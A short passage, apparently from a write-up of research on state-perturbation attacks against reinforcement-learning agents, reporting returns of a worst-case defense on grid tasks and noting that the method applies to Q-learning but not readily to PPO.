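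How good the defense looked again depended on the attack. On the small grid, the cautious agent's return averaged −159 against attackers that could not see its belief and −435 against attackers that could. On the continuous grid, a ten-step greedy-action attack changed an ordinary agent's action in 28% of the states it visited, but the return stayed at about 4.1. An attacker that searched for low-value actions reduced the return to −21.

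Venkatesh and colleagues limit their conclusions to Q-learning and other methods that act greedily on learned values. The worst-case rule needs a Q-value for every action in every candidate state, but PPO normally learns only $V(s)$. Training a separate critic would supply the missing values, but the agent would then choose its actions using the critic instead of the stochastic policy that PPO trained.
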